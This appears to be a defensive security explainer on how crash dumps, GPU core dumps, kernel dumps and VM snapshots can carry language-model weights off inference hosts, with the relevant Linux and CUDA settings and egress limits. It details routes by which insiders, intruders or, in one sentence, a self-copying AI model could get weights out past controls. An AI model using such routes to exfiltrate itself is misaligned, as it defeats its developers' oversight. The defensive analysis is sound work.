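# Crash dumps, memory snapshots and profiling traces that can carry model weights off inference hosts

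## What an inference host holds in memory, and which files leave it

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of learned numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and the matching code can run the model. A server that runs a finished model to answer requests is called an inference host, and it has to keep the weights in memory. When software on the host crashes or slows down, engineers record memory dumps, snapshots, timing traces and log archives to find out why. Several of these files copy part or all of the host's memory, so they can contain part or all of the model.

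Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in a May 2025 report on its security measures that malicious actors with stolen weights could run a model on their own machines, out of reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards. Developers therefore put strict controls on the files that store weights, but a crash dump containing the same weights may well fall under the much looser rules for debugging data.

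In one ordinary kind of fault, a model server stops with an error because the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, has tried to use memory outside its bounds. The error message often points to the wrong place, because the GPU works through its tasks asynchronously and the error surfaces at a later call. *CUDA Core Dump*, a post by Kaichao You on the blog of the open-source inference engine vLLM, describes a case with the GLM-4.5V model. The message pointed to the code that combines results from several GPUs, but the fault was in a small routine that encodes the positions of words. The vLLM developers found the routine with the help of a file that the GPU driver writes at the instant of the fault.

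Suppose the same thing happens on a host that serves customers. The server runs in a container, an isolated package of software that the platform deletes when the program inside it stops, so the engineers have set the driver to write its file to storage that outlives the container. One of them copies the file to her workstation, where she has a debugger and the source code. You recommends settings that leave GPU memory out of the file, since a full dump of a large model server runs to hundreds of gigabytes. Unless the team has applied those settings, her copy carries the model's weights off the host.

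### How large the weights are, and how a model is split

The size of the weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes per parameter. Red Hat, which sells a version of vLLM, gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model in a two-byte format, which needs at least 26 GB. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models in isolated hardware. One trillion parameters at two bytes each would take 2 TB.

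Operators often store a model's weights in fewer bits when they serve it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression by a factor of two or even four is common in serving. The copy in a host's memory can therefore be much smaller than the developer's master copy and still run.

No single GPU holds 2 TB. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the setting that distributes a model over a host's GPUs as one of the four that matter most. With this method, called tensor parallelism, the server cuts each large weight matrix into strips and gives every GPU one strip of each. The largest models also span several hosts, often with different layers on different machines. A dump from one GPU then contains a slice of the model, and Brown and colleagues assume that a part is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Splitting the model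 gives some protection, but less than it seems to, because an operator usually runs many identical copies, and slices from different copies fit together if the copies are cut up in the same way. The missing pieces can come from other hosts, and from crashes weeks apart.

### Where copies of the weights sit

Inference uses the copy of the weights in GPU memory, which is unencrypted. According to a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the arithmetic needs the actual values, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for inference at scale. A trusted execution environment, hardware that encrypts and isolates a program's memory even from the machine's administrator, keeps other software away from that copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that GPU debugging features, including memory dumps, can bypass this isolation, so the hardware has to disable them while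 it computes.

The weights pass through the host's ordinary memory on their way to the GPU. By default, vLLM maps the weight files into the server's address space and reads pieces as it needs them. An "eager" setting reads each file into host memory in full before loading, and vLLM recommends it for weights on network storage. A third setting reads the files into the page cache, the spare memory in which the operating system keeps recently read files. vLLM uses this setting automatically when the weights are on a common type of network file system (NFS) and would fit into 90 per cent of the available memory.

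The page cache belongs to the operating system, not the model server, and the system does not have to empty it once loading ends. A host can keep a complete copy of a weight file there long after the server has moved the weights to the GPU, until another program needs the space. A dump of the whole machine can therefore contain an entire model that a dump of the server alone does not.

Some operators keep weights in host memory on purpose. Red Hat documents a setting, zero by default, that moves a chosen number of gigabytes per GPU into host memory, so that a 24 GB card with 10 GB offloaded behaves like a 34 GB card. Servers that switch between models have a stronger reason to keep weights there, because reloading them from storage is slow. According to vLLM (2025), when two models each fit on a GPU but not both together, reloading takes 30 to 100 seconds or more per switch. vLLM's sleep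 mode avoids most of that wait. At level 1, the server moves the weights from the GPU to host memory and restores them on waking, while at level 2 it discards them.

According to vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation, the server still backs up some data in host memory at level 2. Operators can name parameters to preserve, such as large lookup tables that stay fixed while the rest of the model changes, or the small "draft" model that some servers use to speed up generation. The server also backs up anything else it allocated on the GPU while loading, and if a block of memory mixes parameters with other data, it keeps the whole block. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, vLLM reports that level 2 frees 80 GiB per GPU and backs up 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory. At level 1, the backup would include each GPU's full share of the weights.

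vLLM can also load weights from a small background process on the same machine, which holds them ready so that a server can restart quickly. The weights then outlive a crash of the server. A rule about dumps that names only the server process will miss this one.

Whether a dump of a model server's host memory contains weights depends on the loading method, the offload setting and whether the server was asleep when it crashed. Two crashes of the same software on the same machine can produce one harmless file and one that holds a large share of a model.

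### The diagnostic files

A core dump is a file containing the memory and processor state of one program. The operating system writes it when the program crashes or when an engineer requests it, and the people who maintain the server then move it to the machine where they run their debugger.

When the operating system's kernel fails, the machine can write a kernel crash dump containing the memory of the whole operating system. According to *Core Dumps*, a page from the makers of the security-hardened Linux system Kicksecure, a Windows kernel-mode dump contains all of memory or large sections of it, while a user-mode dump covers a single process. Platform engineers usually analyse a kernel crash dump elsewhere, or send it to the operating system's vendor, because the crashed machine has to return to service.

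A GPU core dump, the file in the example above, contains the state of a program on the GPU and, by default, all of the program's GPU memory. The GPU driver writes one only if someone has switched the feature on. Kaichao You advises against leaving it on in production because it slows the GPU, and would enable it only once engineers can reproduce a fault reliably. Most GPU core dumps should therefore come from debugging sessions rather than live service. This protects valuable weights only if the test machine holds a less valuable model, and a fault that appears with one particular model usually can't be reproduced without that model.

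A memory image is a copy of all of a machine's physical memory, or all of its GPU memory, at one moment. Incident responders take one when they suspect a break-in, and they examine it on another machine to avoid disturbing the evidence. Administrators get much the same file when they take a snapshot of a running virtual machine, memory included, usually to restore the machine later or move it to other hardware.

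Work on speed and memory use also produces allocation records and profiler traces. An allocation record lists which code reserved which blocks of GPU memory, but not their contents, and engineers make one when a server runs out of memory. A profiler trace is a timed record of the operations a program ran. Performance engineers open both in graphical viewers, generally on their own computers, and often attach them to bug reports.

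A debugging bundle is an archive of logs, settings and dumps that a support tool collects so a company can send them to support staff or a vendor. Its contents depend on what the tool finds, which may include a forgotten core dump.

### Egress limits, and what an exemption does to them

An egress limit caps how many bytes may leave a host or a protected zone in a given time. It suits inference because text takes up far fewer bytes than weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that the average user of a text service receives ten pages of output a day, or 5,000 words, about 30 kilobytes. A million such users would receive some 30 GB a day, while the weights of the trillion-parameter model above take up 2 TB. Busy services carry more traffic, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of gigabytes a day moving in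 and out of a provider's data centres.

A cap on the data leaving a data centre limits theft without requiring the defender to guess the thief's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. It adds that text compresses much better than weights do, so a defender can compress the legitimate traffic and lower the cap further. Thieves can compress the weights too, and Brown and colleagues compressed weights far more than is usual in serving, though mostly in tests on small models.

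Anthropic announced a preliminary version of such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and described the size of the weights as a security advantage. It expected rates to fall over time until an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before detection, even after compromising much else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, goes further and calls for hardware to enforce the cap around a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network for the systems that touch the weights directly. It assumes that the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and says that operators need other controls where they are not.

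Diagnostic files undermine a limit on outgoing data. A full GPU core dump is at least as large as the slice of weights inside it, and an engineer can have a good reason to want it on another machine. To allow this, the operator must raise the limit for everyone or exempt the transfer. The argument for a 10 GB daily cap holds only if the cap counts everything that leaves, so capping responses alone does not limit the total when dumps go uncounted. Inspecting the traffic would not help much either. The defender in Brown and colleagues' model checks that outgoing data has the expected format, and a dump from a model server is expected to be an enormous block of floating-point numbers.

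How much damage an exemption does depends on its terms. A dump without GPU memory may be small enough to count against the ordinary allowance. A transfer to a machine inside the same protected zone never reaches the point where the limit applies. For systems that need a lot of data, Thiergart and colleagues recommend placing them inside the enclave, or processing the output there and sending out only the result. The dangerous kind is a standing exemption, such as a rule that traffic to crash-dump storage does not count, because it also applies when nobody is debugging. Anthropic's report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. It does not specify there which exceptions, but large transfers for debugging would be a natural example at any company that serves models.

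### Who could exploit the exemption

An insider is the simplest case. Anthropic separates basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, from sophisticated ones, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. Its security standard of May 2025 covered only basic insiders. An Anthropic employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. An engineer who may read crash dumps but may not access the weights is formally a basic insider, but if the dumps contain GPU memory, she can get the weights without going through that procedure. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network as an insider threat.

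An intruder on an inference host can already reach the weights and needs only a way to get them out. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues both start from this position and assume that the intruder has to hide fragments of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose defending that channel with a second server that checks whether the model could have produced each answer. For a 1 TB model with about 1 TB of traffic a day, they estimate that the check would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200. The estimate covers only answers. If the host may also send dumps past the limit on outgoing data, the intruder doesn't need to hide anything in an answer.

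Rinberg and colleagues also describe a theft in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. A bad software update that crashes a whole fleet produces a similar burst without an attacker, because hundreds of hosts upload dumps within minutes. A malicious upload is easy to miss among them.

The remaining adversary breaks into the machine where dumps are collected, without touching an inference host. That machine may be an engineer's workstation, a shared storage area or a vendor's support system, and unlike the host, it probably has ordinary internet access. The files on it have already passed the egress limit with permission. Anthropic's list of attack routes includes compromised employee devices and third-party services as ways to get data out, and dumps put weights on both. A shared store that keeps dumps for months can gather slices from different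 GPUs and hosts until it holds a complete model, which no single crash would have exposed.

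## Process core dumps, kernel crash dumps and virtual machine snapshots

When a program crashes on a Linux host, the kernel checks whether it may write a core dump and where to send it, then goes through the program's memory block by block, selecting what to write. Operators can change the outcome at each step, but most probably keep the defaults, which select memory by how the program obtained it, regardless of its contents.

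### From the signal to the file

The kernel can send a running program (a process) a short notice called a signal. Certain signals, such as the one for accessing memory outside the process's bounds, end the process and leave a core dump. According to the Linux manual page *core(5)*, an engineer can also use a command in the GDB debugger to take a core dump of a process that is still running.

The kernel does not write a core dump in some cases, such as when the program's executable file lacks read permission. This keeps secret program code out of dumps, but no similar rule covers secret data, so the kernel can still dump an ordinary Python interpreter that has a valuable model in memory.

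Next the kernel reads a setting called core_pattern. If the setting holds a file name, the kernel writes the dump there, by default to a file named "core" in the program's working directory. The kernel looks up the path in the crashing program's own view of the file system, so a dump from a server in a container lands inside the container and is usually deleted along with it.

If core_pattern begins with a vertical bar, the kernel treats the rest of the line as a command. It runs this command, called a core dump handler, as root on the host, outside any container, and feeds it the dump. The handler can store the dump, upload it, or extract a summary and discard the rest, so an operator has to know what the handler does to know where dumps go.

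Each process also has a core dump size limit, RLIMIT_CORE. A limit of zero prevents the kernel from writing a core file, but the kernel does not enforce the limit when it passes the dump to a handler. Even if an operator sets the limit to zero for a model server, a crash-reporting tool installed later could collect the server's dumps, depending on whether the tool applies the limit. The handler in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, processes a dump only if the limit allows it.

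A core dump size limit above zero cuts the file off at that size. Android's copy of the kernel source has an optional setting, core_sort_vma, that makes the kernel write the smallest blocks of memory first. A cut-off dump then keeps the small blocks, such as the call stack, and loses the largest ones, which on a model server are the most likely to hold weights. With the setting off, the kernel writes blocks in address order, and the cut can fall anywhere. Either way, part of a large block of weights can still fill the space left below the limit.

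### Which memory the kernel writes

Every process has a number called coredump_filter, and each binary digit of it controls whether one type of memory goes into the core dump. A process inherits the number from the one that started it, so a launch script can set it for a whole model server. The default is 33 in hexadecimal, or 110011 in binary, which turns on digits 0, 1, 4 and 5 (counting from 0 on the right).

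Digit 0 covers private anonymous memory, a program's ordinary working memory. "Anonymous" means that no file on disk backs the memory, and "private" means that other processes do not see changes to it. Digit 1 covers anonymous memory shared between processes. Digit 4 adds the first page of program files, to help identify them, and digit 5 adds private memory in "huge pages", large units that an administrator reserves in advance. Digits 2 and 3, which are off by default, cover file-backed memory.

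By default, the kernel leaves file-backed memory out of core dumps because a debugger can read the file instead. This excludes weights that a server maps from a file, as vLLM does by default. Although it wasn't designed to protect weights, this is probably the most important default for the defender. It has two exceptions that are easy to trigger.

When a program writes to a private mapping of a file, the kernel gives the program its own copy of each changed page. In the kernel source that Android publishes, one such change is enough for the kernel to treat the entire mapping as ordinary memory and write all of it to a core dump. If a server maps a 5 GB weight file this way and corrects a few numbers in place, a later core dump contains all 5 GB of weights, although only a few kilobytes changed.

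When writing a core dump, the kernel treats shared memory as anonymous if its file no longer has a name on disk. Kernel developer Roland McGrath explained why in *ELF core dump options* (Linux kernel mailing list, 2007): the kernel checks whether anyone will probably find the file on disk later, because if not, the dump is the only place to recover the contents. This makes sense for debugging. But if an operator deletes the local weight file after loading it, to leave less for an intruder to find, the kernel writes a shared mapping of that file to the dump when it would otherwise have skipped it.

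Weights copied into ordinary memory fall under bit 0 of the core dump filter, so the kernel writes them to the dump. This includes weights loaded with vLLM's "eager" option while the host copy exists, and generally any weights that a server moves from the GPU into normally allocated memory.

Servers often pin the memory they use for transfers to the GPU, which stops the operating system from moving it or swapping it to disk. Pinning doesn't affect whether memory goes into a core dump, because the kernel's selection code doesn't check for it. The outcome depends on where the memory came from. If the server allocated an ordinary buffer and then pinned it, the buffer is still private anonymous memory and goes into the dump. If the GPU driver supplied the buffer, the kernel skips it if the driver marked it as device memory or as memory not to be dumped. Two loaders that both use pinned memory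 can therefore give opposite results, and the only safe way to find out is to crash a test server loaded with a worthless model and check the size of the dump file.

Shared memory lets several processes on a host use the same weights without a copy for each. Under the default filter, the kernel writes shared memory to the dump if it has no named file behind it. A block that still has a name, as files in Linux's in-memory file system do until someone removes them, falls under digit 3 and stays out. Many programs remove the name as soon as every process has opened the block, so that the memory frees itself when the last process exits, but this also puts the weights into the dump. For huge pages, the kernel by default writes private ones and leaves out shared ones.

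A process core dump does not include the GPU's own memory. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel never dumps device memory that a program can address directly, such as a graphics card's frame buffer. If a server maps its weight files, copies them to the GPU and keeps no other copy on the host, its core dump after a crash can contain almost no weights.

### Marking memory that must not be dumped

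An operator could keep ordinary copies of the weights out of a dump by switching off digit 0. But the same digit covers the program's stack (the record of which function called which) and nearly all its working data, so the dump would keep only a list of threads and some processor registers. An engineer could do little with that for most crashes.

The Linux kernel's *coredump* change added a flag, MADV_DONTDUMP, that lets a program exclude particular regions of memory from its core dump. In a message archived by Openwall (2012), the developer of the patch explained that the existing filter selects types of memory, but he needed to exclude particular addresses. He was working with QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, and its core dumps contained all the memory of the machine inside. In the patch, he also mentioned a second use, for security-sensitive programs that must be certain that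 parts of their memory stay out of a dump. In 2018, a developer on a list archived by Openwall (2018) called the filter "cumbersome" and asked for a way to exclude single regions, and a colleague told him that the flag existed.

A program can mark a range of addresses with MADV_DONTDUMP, and the kernel then leaves that range out of core dumps. According to the manual text archived on Patchwork, the flag takes precedence over the process's coredump_filter setting, so widening the filter does not add the marked memory to the dump. MADV_DODUMP cancels the flag.

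The program itself has to set the flag, so an administrator who only runs the model server cannot control it unless the server's developers provide a setting. Within one server, the loader, the numerical library underneath it and the code that offloads layers to the host may each allocate memory for weights, and each copy needs its own mark. The kernel treats an unmarked copy as ordinary private memory and writes it to the dump. The rules apply only to the kernel's own dump writer. If an engineer copies a running server's memory with a debugger, the marked ranges stay out only if the debugger also respects the flag.

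Excluding the weights from a dump loses little diagnostic information. An engineer investigating a crash wants to know which function failed and with what arguments, and the weights are the same as in the original file. The exception is a fault that corrupts the weights in memory, but a checksum computed on the host would usually be enough in that case.

### Where handlers put the dump

By default, systemd's handler compresses each dump and stores it on the host in /var/lib/systemd/coredump. According to systemd's *coredump.conf(5)*, it does the same for containers, so a containerised server's dump remains after the container is removed. Full-system containers can instead receive and store their own dumps, which systemd recommends for security, but a typical model server's container is too minimal for that.

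On 64-bit systems the handler saves dumps of up to 32 GB each, enough for the 13-billion-parameter model that takes 26 GB at two bytes per number. Larger models can also fit if several processes share them. A model of 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB, or 17.5 GB for each of eight processes. If all eight hold their share in ordinary host memory when they crash, every file stays below the limit and the directory can contain the complete model. By default, the kernel lets any number of processes send dumps to a handler at the same time. The handler keeps the total below 10 per cent of the disk, which would still leave room for 140 GB on a 1.4 TB disk. It deletes files after a few days, but nightly backups may have copied them by then.

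Even with "Storage=none", systemd temporarily writes the dump to disk so that it can extract a stack trace. Only the additional setting "ProcessSizeMax=0" prevents this, and the two settings together leave just a log entry. For a model server, "Storage=none" alone is arguably the better compromise, because engineers get the trace in the system log and the file does not stay on the disk to be copied. The log entry also needs some care because it can record the crashed program's environment variables, where operators often keep passwords, perhaps including the one for the storage that holds the weight files.

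Patchew's *coredump* (2025) describes a change that lets the kernel send dumps to a long-running service over a local socket. One motive was that the kernel starts a new, fully privileged copy of systemd's handler for every crash, and such handlers have had security flaws. Brauner's *coredump* describes an extension that lets the service choose, for each crash, whether to have the kernel write the dump, generate the dump itself, or reject it. An inference host could then enforce a rule such as "no dumps from model servers" in one place.

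A further patch, still under review on 21 August 2026, would let the service choose which types of memory to dump for each crash. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a record from an automated kernel-testing system, reproduces the patch's text. The service's choice would replace the crashed program's filter, so it could shrink the dump to almost nothing or add the mapped weight files that the default leaves out. Memory marked with MADV_DONTDUMP would still be excluded, so developers have good reason to set the flag even where the present filter already excludes the weights.

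### Kernel crash dumps

When the Linux kernel fails, no healthy system remains to write a dump file, so kdump starts a second, small kernel from a reserved area of memory. The second kernel can read the failed system's memory as one very large file, which the tool makedumpfile usually copies. According to Ubuntu's manual page, makedumpfile can compress the data and leave out pages that analysis does not need.

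ManKier's *makedumpfile* lists five levels of exclusion:

- 1 drops pages filled with zeros
- 2 drops cached file pages without the "private" flag, a mark for pages to which the kernel has attached extra data
- 4 drops all cached file pages
- 8 drops the data of user processes
- 16 drops free pages.

An administrator adds up the numbers, so 31 drops all five types and 0 drops none.

Level 8 removes weights that the model server holds in its own memory, but not a weight file in the page cache, which does not count as process data and needs level 4. Weights can also remain in free pages, which need level 16, because Linux normally clears a page when it gives it to another program, not when the previous program releases it. The weights of a server that exited a minute before the kernel failed may therefore still be in memory. Only a level that includes 4, 8 and 16 covers all of these cases.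 Even level 31 may not remove everything, because buffers that the GPU driver allocated for itself fit none of the five types.

Many Linux distributions set the level to 31, but it is a single number in a configuration file, and an administrator debugging a persistent kernel fault may well lower it. The level can also vary between crashes on the same machine. If administrators give makedumpfile a list such as "11,31", it tries 11 first and moves to 31 only if the file exceeds a size limit or the disk is full. Level 11 (1 + 2 + 8) keeps free pages and some cached files, so the dump reveals more when the host has plenty of free disk space.

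The dump may leave the host while the second kernel is writing it. Red Hat's *Supported kdump configurations and targets* lists disks on networked storage servers among the places its current system can write a dump. The second kernel runs little besides the dump tool, so monitoring software on the host will probably not detect the transfer. An egress limit has to be enforced in the network to catch it.

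Engineers usually lose little at level 31 because they mainly need the kernel's own data. A fault that damages cached files or user programs' memory is harder to diagnose without the damaged pages.

### Virtual machine snapshots and hibernation

Many inference hosts are virtual machines (guests), which a program called a hypervisor runs on a larger physical machine. The hypervisor gives each guest a block of memory and has almost no information about its contents. A snapshot that includes memory copies this block, including page cache, shared memory and freed pages, except memory the guest has already returned to the hypervisor. The guest's dump filters and MADV_DONTDUMP marks have no effect, because the guest's kernel enforces them but the hypervisor makes the copy.

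A hypervisor crash can produce nearly the same file by accident. QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the physical machine, and the guest's memory is part of that process's memory. QEMU's start-up option dump-guest-core controls whether a core dump includes the guest's memory. The default is to include it, though the software that launches QEMU often turns this off. A customer renting a virtual machine may have no control over this setting and may never learn that a dump exists.

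A disk-only snapshot leaves out memory but contains whatever is on the virtual disk, which can include a local weight file and stored core dumps.

To hibernate, the guest's operating system writes its own memory to disk and shuts down, then reads the memory back on the next start. It has a record of which pages are free or can be read again from their files and can skip them, so a hibernation file may be smaller than a snapshot. It must keep the rest, including memory marked with MADV_DONTDUMP, or the programs could not continue. Physical inference servers have little reason to hibernate, but some cloud providers offer hibernation to save money on idle virtual machines. The file then sits on a disk that the provider may copy or back up.

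An attached GPU's memory sits on the card, outside the memory that the hypervisor gave the guest. If the guest controls the whole card directly, the hypervisor usually cannot read the card's memory, and it may refuse to take a memory snapshot at all because the GPU would be empty when the machine was restored. Some GPU drivers can save and restore the card's memory, mainly so that operators can move virtual machines between servers, and a snapshot taken that way must include that memory. Hibernation also requires the driver to store the GPU's memory somewhere if the model is to keep running afterwards. An operator should test the exact combination of hypervisor, driver and card with a harmless model before relying on this behavior.

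| File | Weights included by default? | What excludes them | Diagnostic value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core dump, weights mapped from a file | No, unless the program wrote to a private mapping or someone deleted the file behind a shared one | Filter digits 2 and 3 off (the default); MADV_DONTDUMP closes both exceptions | Almost none |
| Core dump, weights in ordinary memory | Yes | MADV_DONTDUMP, set by the program | Evidence of corrupted weights |
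| Core dump, weights in pinned buffers | Yes if the program allocated the buffer; otherwise the driver's choice | MADV_DONTDUMP, set by the program | Contents of unfinished transfers |
| Core dump, weights in shared memory | Yes if no named file stands behind it (shared huge pages: no) | MADV_DONTDUMP, or filter digit 1 off | With digit 1 off, also messages between processes |
| Kernel crash dump | Yes at level 0; largely no at level 31 | Level 31 | User programs' memory and cached files |
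| Core dump of QEMU | Yes, unless the launching software changes it | dump-guest-core=off | The guest's state at the crash |
| Snapshot with memory | Yes; GPU memory only if the driver can save it | Disk-only snapshots | The running state |
| Hibernation file | Yes, for weights in programs' memory | Switching hibernation off | None, since its purpose is to resume work |

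## GPU core dumps and saved GPU memory

A GPU core dump covers the memory on the graphics card, which the operating system's dump of a model server leaves out. Neither the dump filter nor the MADV_DONTDUMP mark affects the GPU dump. On an inference host, it is usually the more dangerous of the two files because it can include the server's working copy of the weights. Most public documentation covers NVIDIA, whose GPUs run most large models, and its programming platform, CUDA.

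### How a dump starts and where it goes

NVIDIA's driver writes no GPU core dumps by default. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* reference lists one setting for dumps after a fault and another for dumps on request, and both start off. An engineer can turn them on with environment variables set before the program starts, or the program can turn them on by calling the driver.

When GPU core dumps on faults are enabled, an illegal memory access on the GPU makes the driver save the GPU's state and abort the server's process. The abort normally produces a host core dump as well. Kaichao You found the host file of little use for GPU faults, and an operator can suppress it with the usual core dump limits. NVIDIA's own option for this, skip_abort, is a worse choice because in You's tests it had a bug that could hide the fault and let the program continue with possibly corrupted data.

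Some failures, including running out of GPU memory and hardware errors on the link between GPUs, produce no dump, but a healthy server can produce one while shutting down. GPUs that work together often map each other's memory, and if one process exits first, another may try to access memory that no longer exists. You warns engineers not to mistake these false alarms for real bugs. They are also a security risk, since a fleet with dumps switched on could write out GPU memory during ordinary restarts.

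A GPU routine (called a kernel, though unrelated to the operating system's kernel) causes no fault when it hangs. For hangs, the driver can open a named pipe, a special file through which one program passes data to another, and dump the GPU's state when somebody writes to it. *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* demonstrates this on a test program stuck in an endless loop. The pipe's name starts with "corepipe.cuda" by default, and any account with permission to write to the pipe can request a dump.

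An engineer can also take a dump with NVIDIA's debugger. Its manual, *CUDA-GDB*, lists a command, added in version 12.7, that writes a dump without killing the program. This probably works even when both driver settings are off.

The driver names the file "core.cuda" plus the host name and process number, and puts it in the program's working directory unless a setting gives another path. Since version 11.4, that path can be a named pipe, which streams the dump straight into another program without needing a file on the host's disk. A defender can use that program to extract the findings and discard the rest, but a tool that searches the disk for large files named "core.cuda" will miss a dump sent this way.

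According to NVIDIA's reference, a server can also register functions that run before a dump starts and after it is complete. The driver waits while they run, so the server's developers could use them to raise an alert or encrypt the finished file.

### Where the weights are on a GPU

The settings that shrink a dump refer to four types of GPU memory. Global memory is the card's main memory, tens of gigabytes or more on a data-centre GPU, and every thread can read it. It holds the weights and the cache that stores the state of current conversations. Shared memory is a small, fast store on the chip for a group of threads working together. Local memory belongs to a single thread and holds values that do not fit in its registers, the tiny stores that instructions work on directly. Constant banks, which NVIDIA describes as two-dimensional arrays in the GPU's constant address space, hold read-only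 values such as the arguments the program passed when it started a routine.

Weights pass through shared memory and registers while the GPU multiplies them, so a dump of either can contain fragments of the weights. On a current data-centre GPU, shared memory and registers each hold a few tens of megabytes across the whole chip, and their combined capacity is less than 0.1 per cent of an 80 GB card's main memory.

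### The skip flags

With no flags set, the driver saves all the memory it can reach in the GPU context (the program's address space on the GPU), so a full dump of a large model is very big. Five flags each leave out one type of data.

| Flag | What it leaves out | Weights in it? | What debugging loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| skip_global_memory | The GPU's main memory | Yes, practically all of them | The contents of every array |
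| skip_shared_memory | Working memory of a group of threads | Fragments in use at the fault | Intermediate results |
| skip_local_memory | Each thread's private memory | Hardly any | Variables that did not fit in registers |
| skip_constbank_memory | Arguments and constants | Practically none | The array sizes and addresses given to the routine |
| skip_nonrelocated_elf_images | Some copies of the compiled GPU code | No | Little, if the same build is at hand |

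Only skip_global_memory does much to keep weights out of a GPU core dump, and it omits all global memory. None of the flags in NVIDIA's reference excludes a single array, as MADV_DONTDUMP can on the host, so an engineer cannot drop the weights and keep a small index table that she suspects is faulty.

With this flag set, the driver's log in You's test of the hanging program recorded 0 bytes of global memory written, even though the program had an array of 16 numbers there. This contradicts a literal reading of NVIDIA's description, which says the dump will leave out global data "that does not belong to any context". A server's arrays do belong to its context, so on that reading the weights would stay in the dump.

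According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the debugger's programming interface, skip_global_memory also covered constant banks until version 12.6 gave them their own flag, skip_constbank_memory. NVIDIA made the change because constant banks are usually small enough to dump by default, but dumping them caused trouble on at least one new GPU model. In *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of B200 GPUs made many GPU threads fail at once. Sometimes no file appeared, and sometimes the file crashed the debugger. Adding skip_constbank_memory solved the problem. You noted in August 2025 that NVIDIA's documentation did not mention the flag, but the current reference does. An operator worried only about weights can leave constant banks in the dump unless dumps fail, because the arguments they hold are among the most useful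 things in the file.

Older guides recommend a "lightweight" setting that leaves out GPU memory. NVIDIA deprecated it in CUDA 12.5 in favour of the flags and removed support for its environment variable in 13.0. If a launch script still relies on the variable, the next fault presumably produces a full dump. The replacement is a single combined flag, which covers all five types of data in the CUDA 13.3 edition of NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*.

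Old drivers may also write GPU memory to the dump despite the flags. Another user in the forum thread set all five flags on an H100 GPU, and the log still showed the driver writing 60,664,320,160 bytes of global memory, about 61 GB. The user had a driver from the 535 series, which NVIDIA first released with CUDA 12.2, well before the flags replaced the lightweight setting. The thread doesn't explain the result, but this driver probably ignores the variable.

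NVIDIA's memory checker, Compute Sanitizer, can also write dumps. In *running compute-sanitizer with memcheck tool with command line*, a user who wanted to leave global memory out of the dump got a message that the tool does not support the variable that sets the flags.

Each driver call that sets the flags replaces all earlier ones. If a server sets the skip flags at start-up and a later call sets only the flag for compressed output, the dump will include global memory again, unless the skip flags were also set through an environment variable. NVIDIA also warns that mixing the flags with the deprecated settings can have undefined results.

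Checking the configuration isn't enough, because there are so many ways to end up with a full dump. If an engineer switches it on, the driver can print a progress log that includes the number of bytes of global memory written to the dump. An operator could raise an alarm whenever that number is above zero.

### One fault with a full and a reduced dump

The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section has 17.5 GB of weights on each of eight GPUs. Suppose the server runs one process per GPU and fills 72 GB of each 80 GB card, mostly with weights and conversation cache, and a routine then reads past the end of an array.

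If only one GPU faults, a full dump is about 72 GB and contains an eighth of the weights. But the GPUs in such a server run the same routines on their own slices of the model, so a programming error often hits all of them at once. Eight processes then write eight files, which total 576 GB and contain the complete model and the cached state of customers' conversations.

Full dumps are also slow, which gives engineers a practical reason to avoid them. At a disk speed of 2 GB per second, the eight files take almost five minutes to write, and the server may be unable to restart until the writing finishes. You's reduced dump of the small test program took less than a second.

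The reduced dump still contains the fault type, the thread and instruction that caused it, the registers and the call stack. This was enough in the GLM-4.5V case, where the vLLM developers needed only the name of the faulty routine. In another of You's tests, a program tried to fill an array a million times larger than the one it had reserved. The reduced dump contained the name of the fill routine and showed that the program had started it with 40,960 blocks of threads. That was far too many for the small array, which pointed to the mistake.

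A reduced dump can also explain a hang without needing the weights. In the endless-loop test it gave the exact source line, and the vLLM developers used the same methods to find a hang in their attention code that came from an example in a library they had built on. Line numbers appear only if the GPU code is compiled with line information, which vLLM's default build leaves out to save space. Without it, the dump gives only the routine's name. For routines that the compiler has merged from many smaller ones, the debugger may show no line or an unhelpful one, and recovering the full chain of calls required disassembling the compiled code.

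Reduced dumps are less useful for diagnosing corrupted values. If a routine reads a bad index from an array and jumps to an invalid address, the reduced dump shows the address but not the array. The engineer can't tell whether one entry or the whole array was wrong, or which earlier routine wrote it. A fault that produces wrong answers without an illegal access doesn't trigger a dump, and a dump taken on request without global memory would reveal little about it.

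In such cases an engineer can reproduce the fault on a model with the same shape and random weights, and take a full dump of that model. This should work when the fault depends on array sizes or settings, as it did with GLM-4.5V, but not when it depends on the weight values. Another CUDA setting stops the GPU at the fault and leaves its memory intact until someone attaches a debugger. The engineer can then examine every array without writing a file, but the server is out of service in the meantime and someone has to be available to debug it.

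The advice to leave dumps off in production until a fault is reproducible conflicts with advice on debugging rare faults. zdevito (2022), a programmer writing about the same kind of error, recommends a core dump for bugs that seldom occur, because running the program under the debugger is impractical for them. An operator with a fault that appears once a week across a large fleet cannot follow both recommendations.

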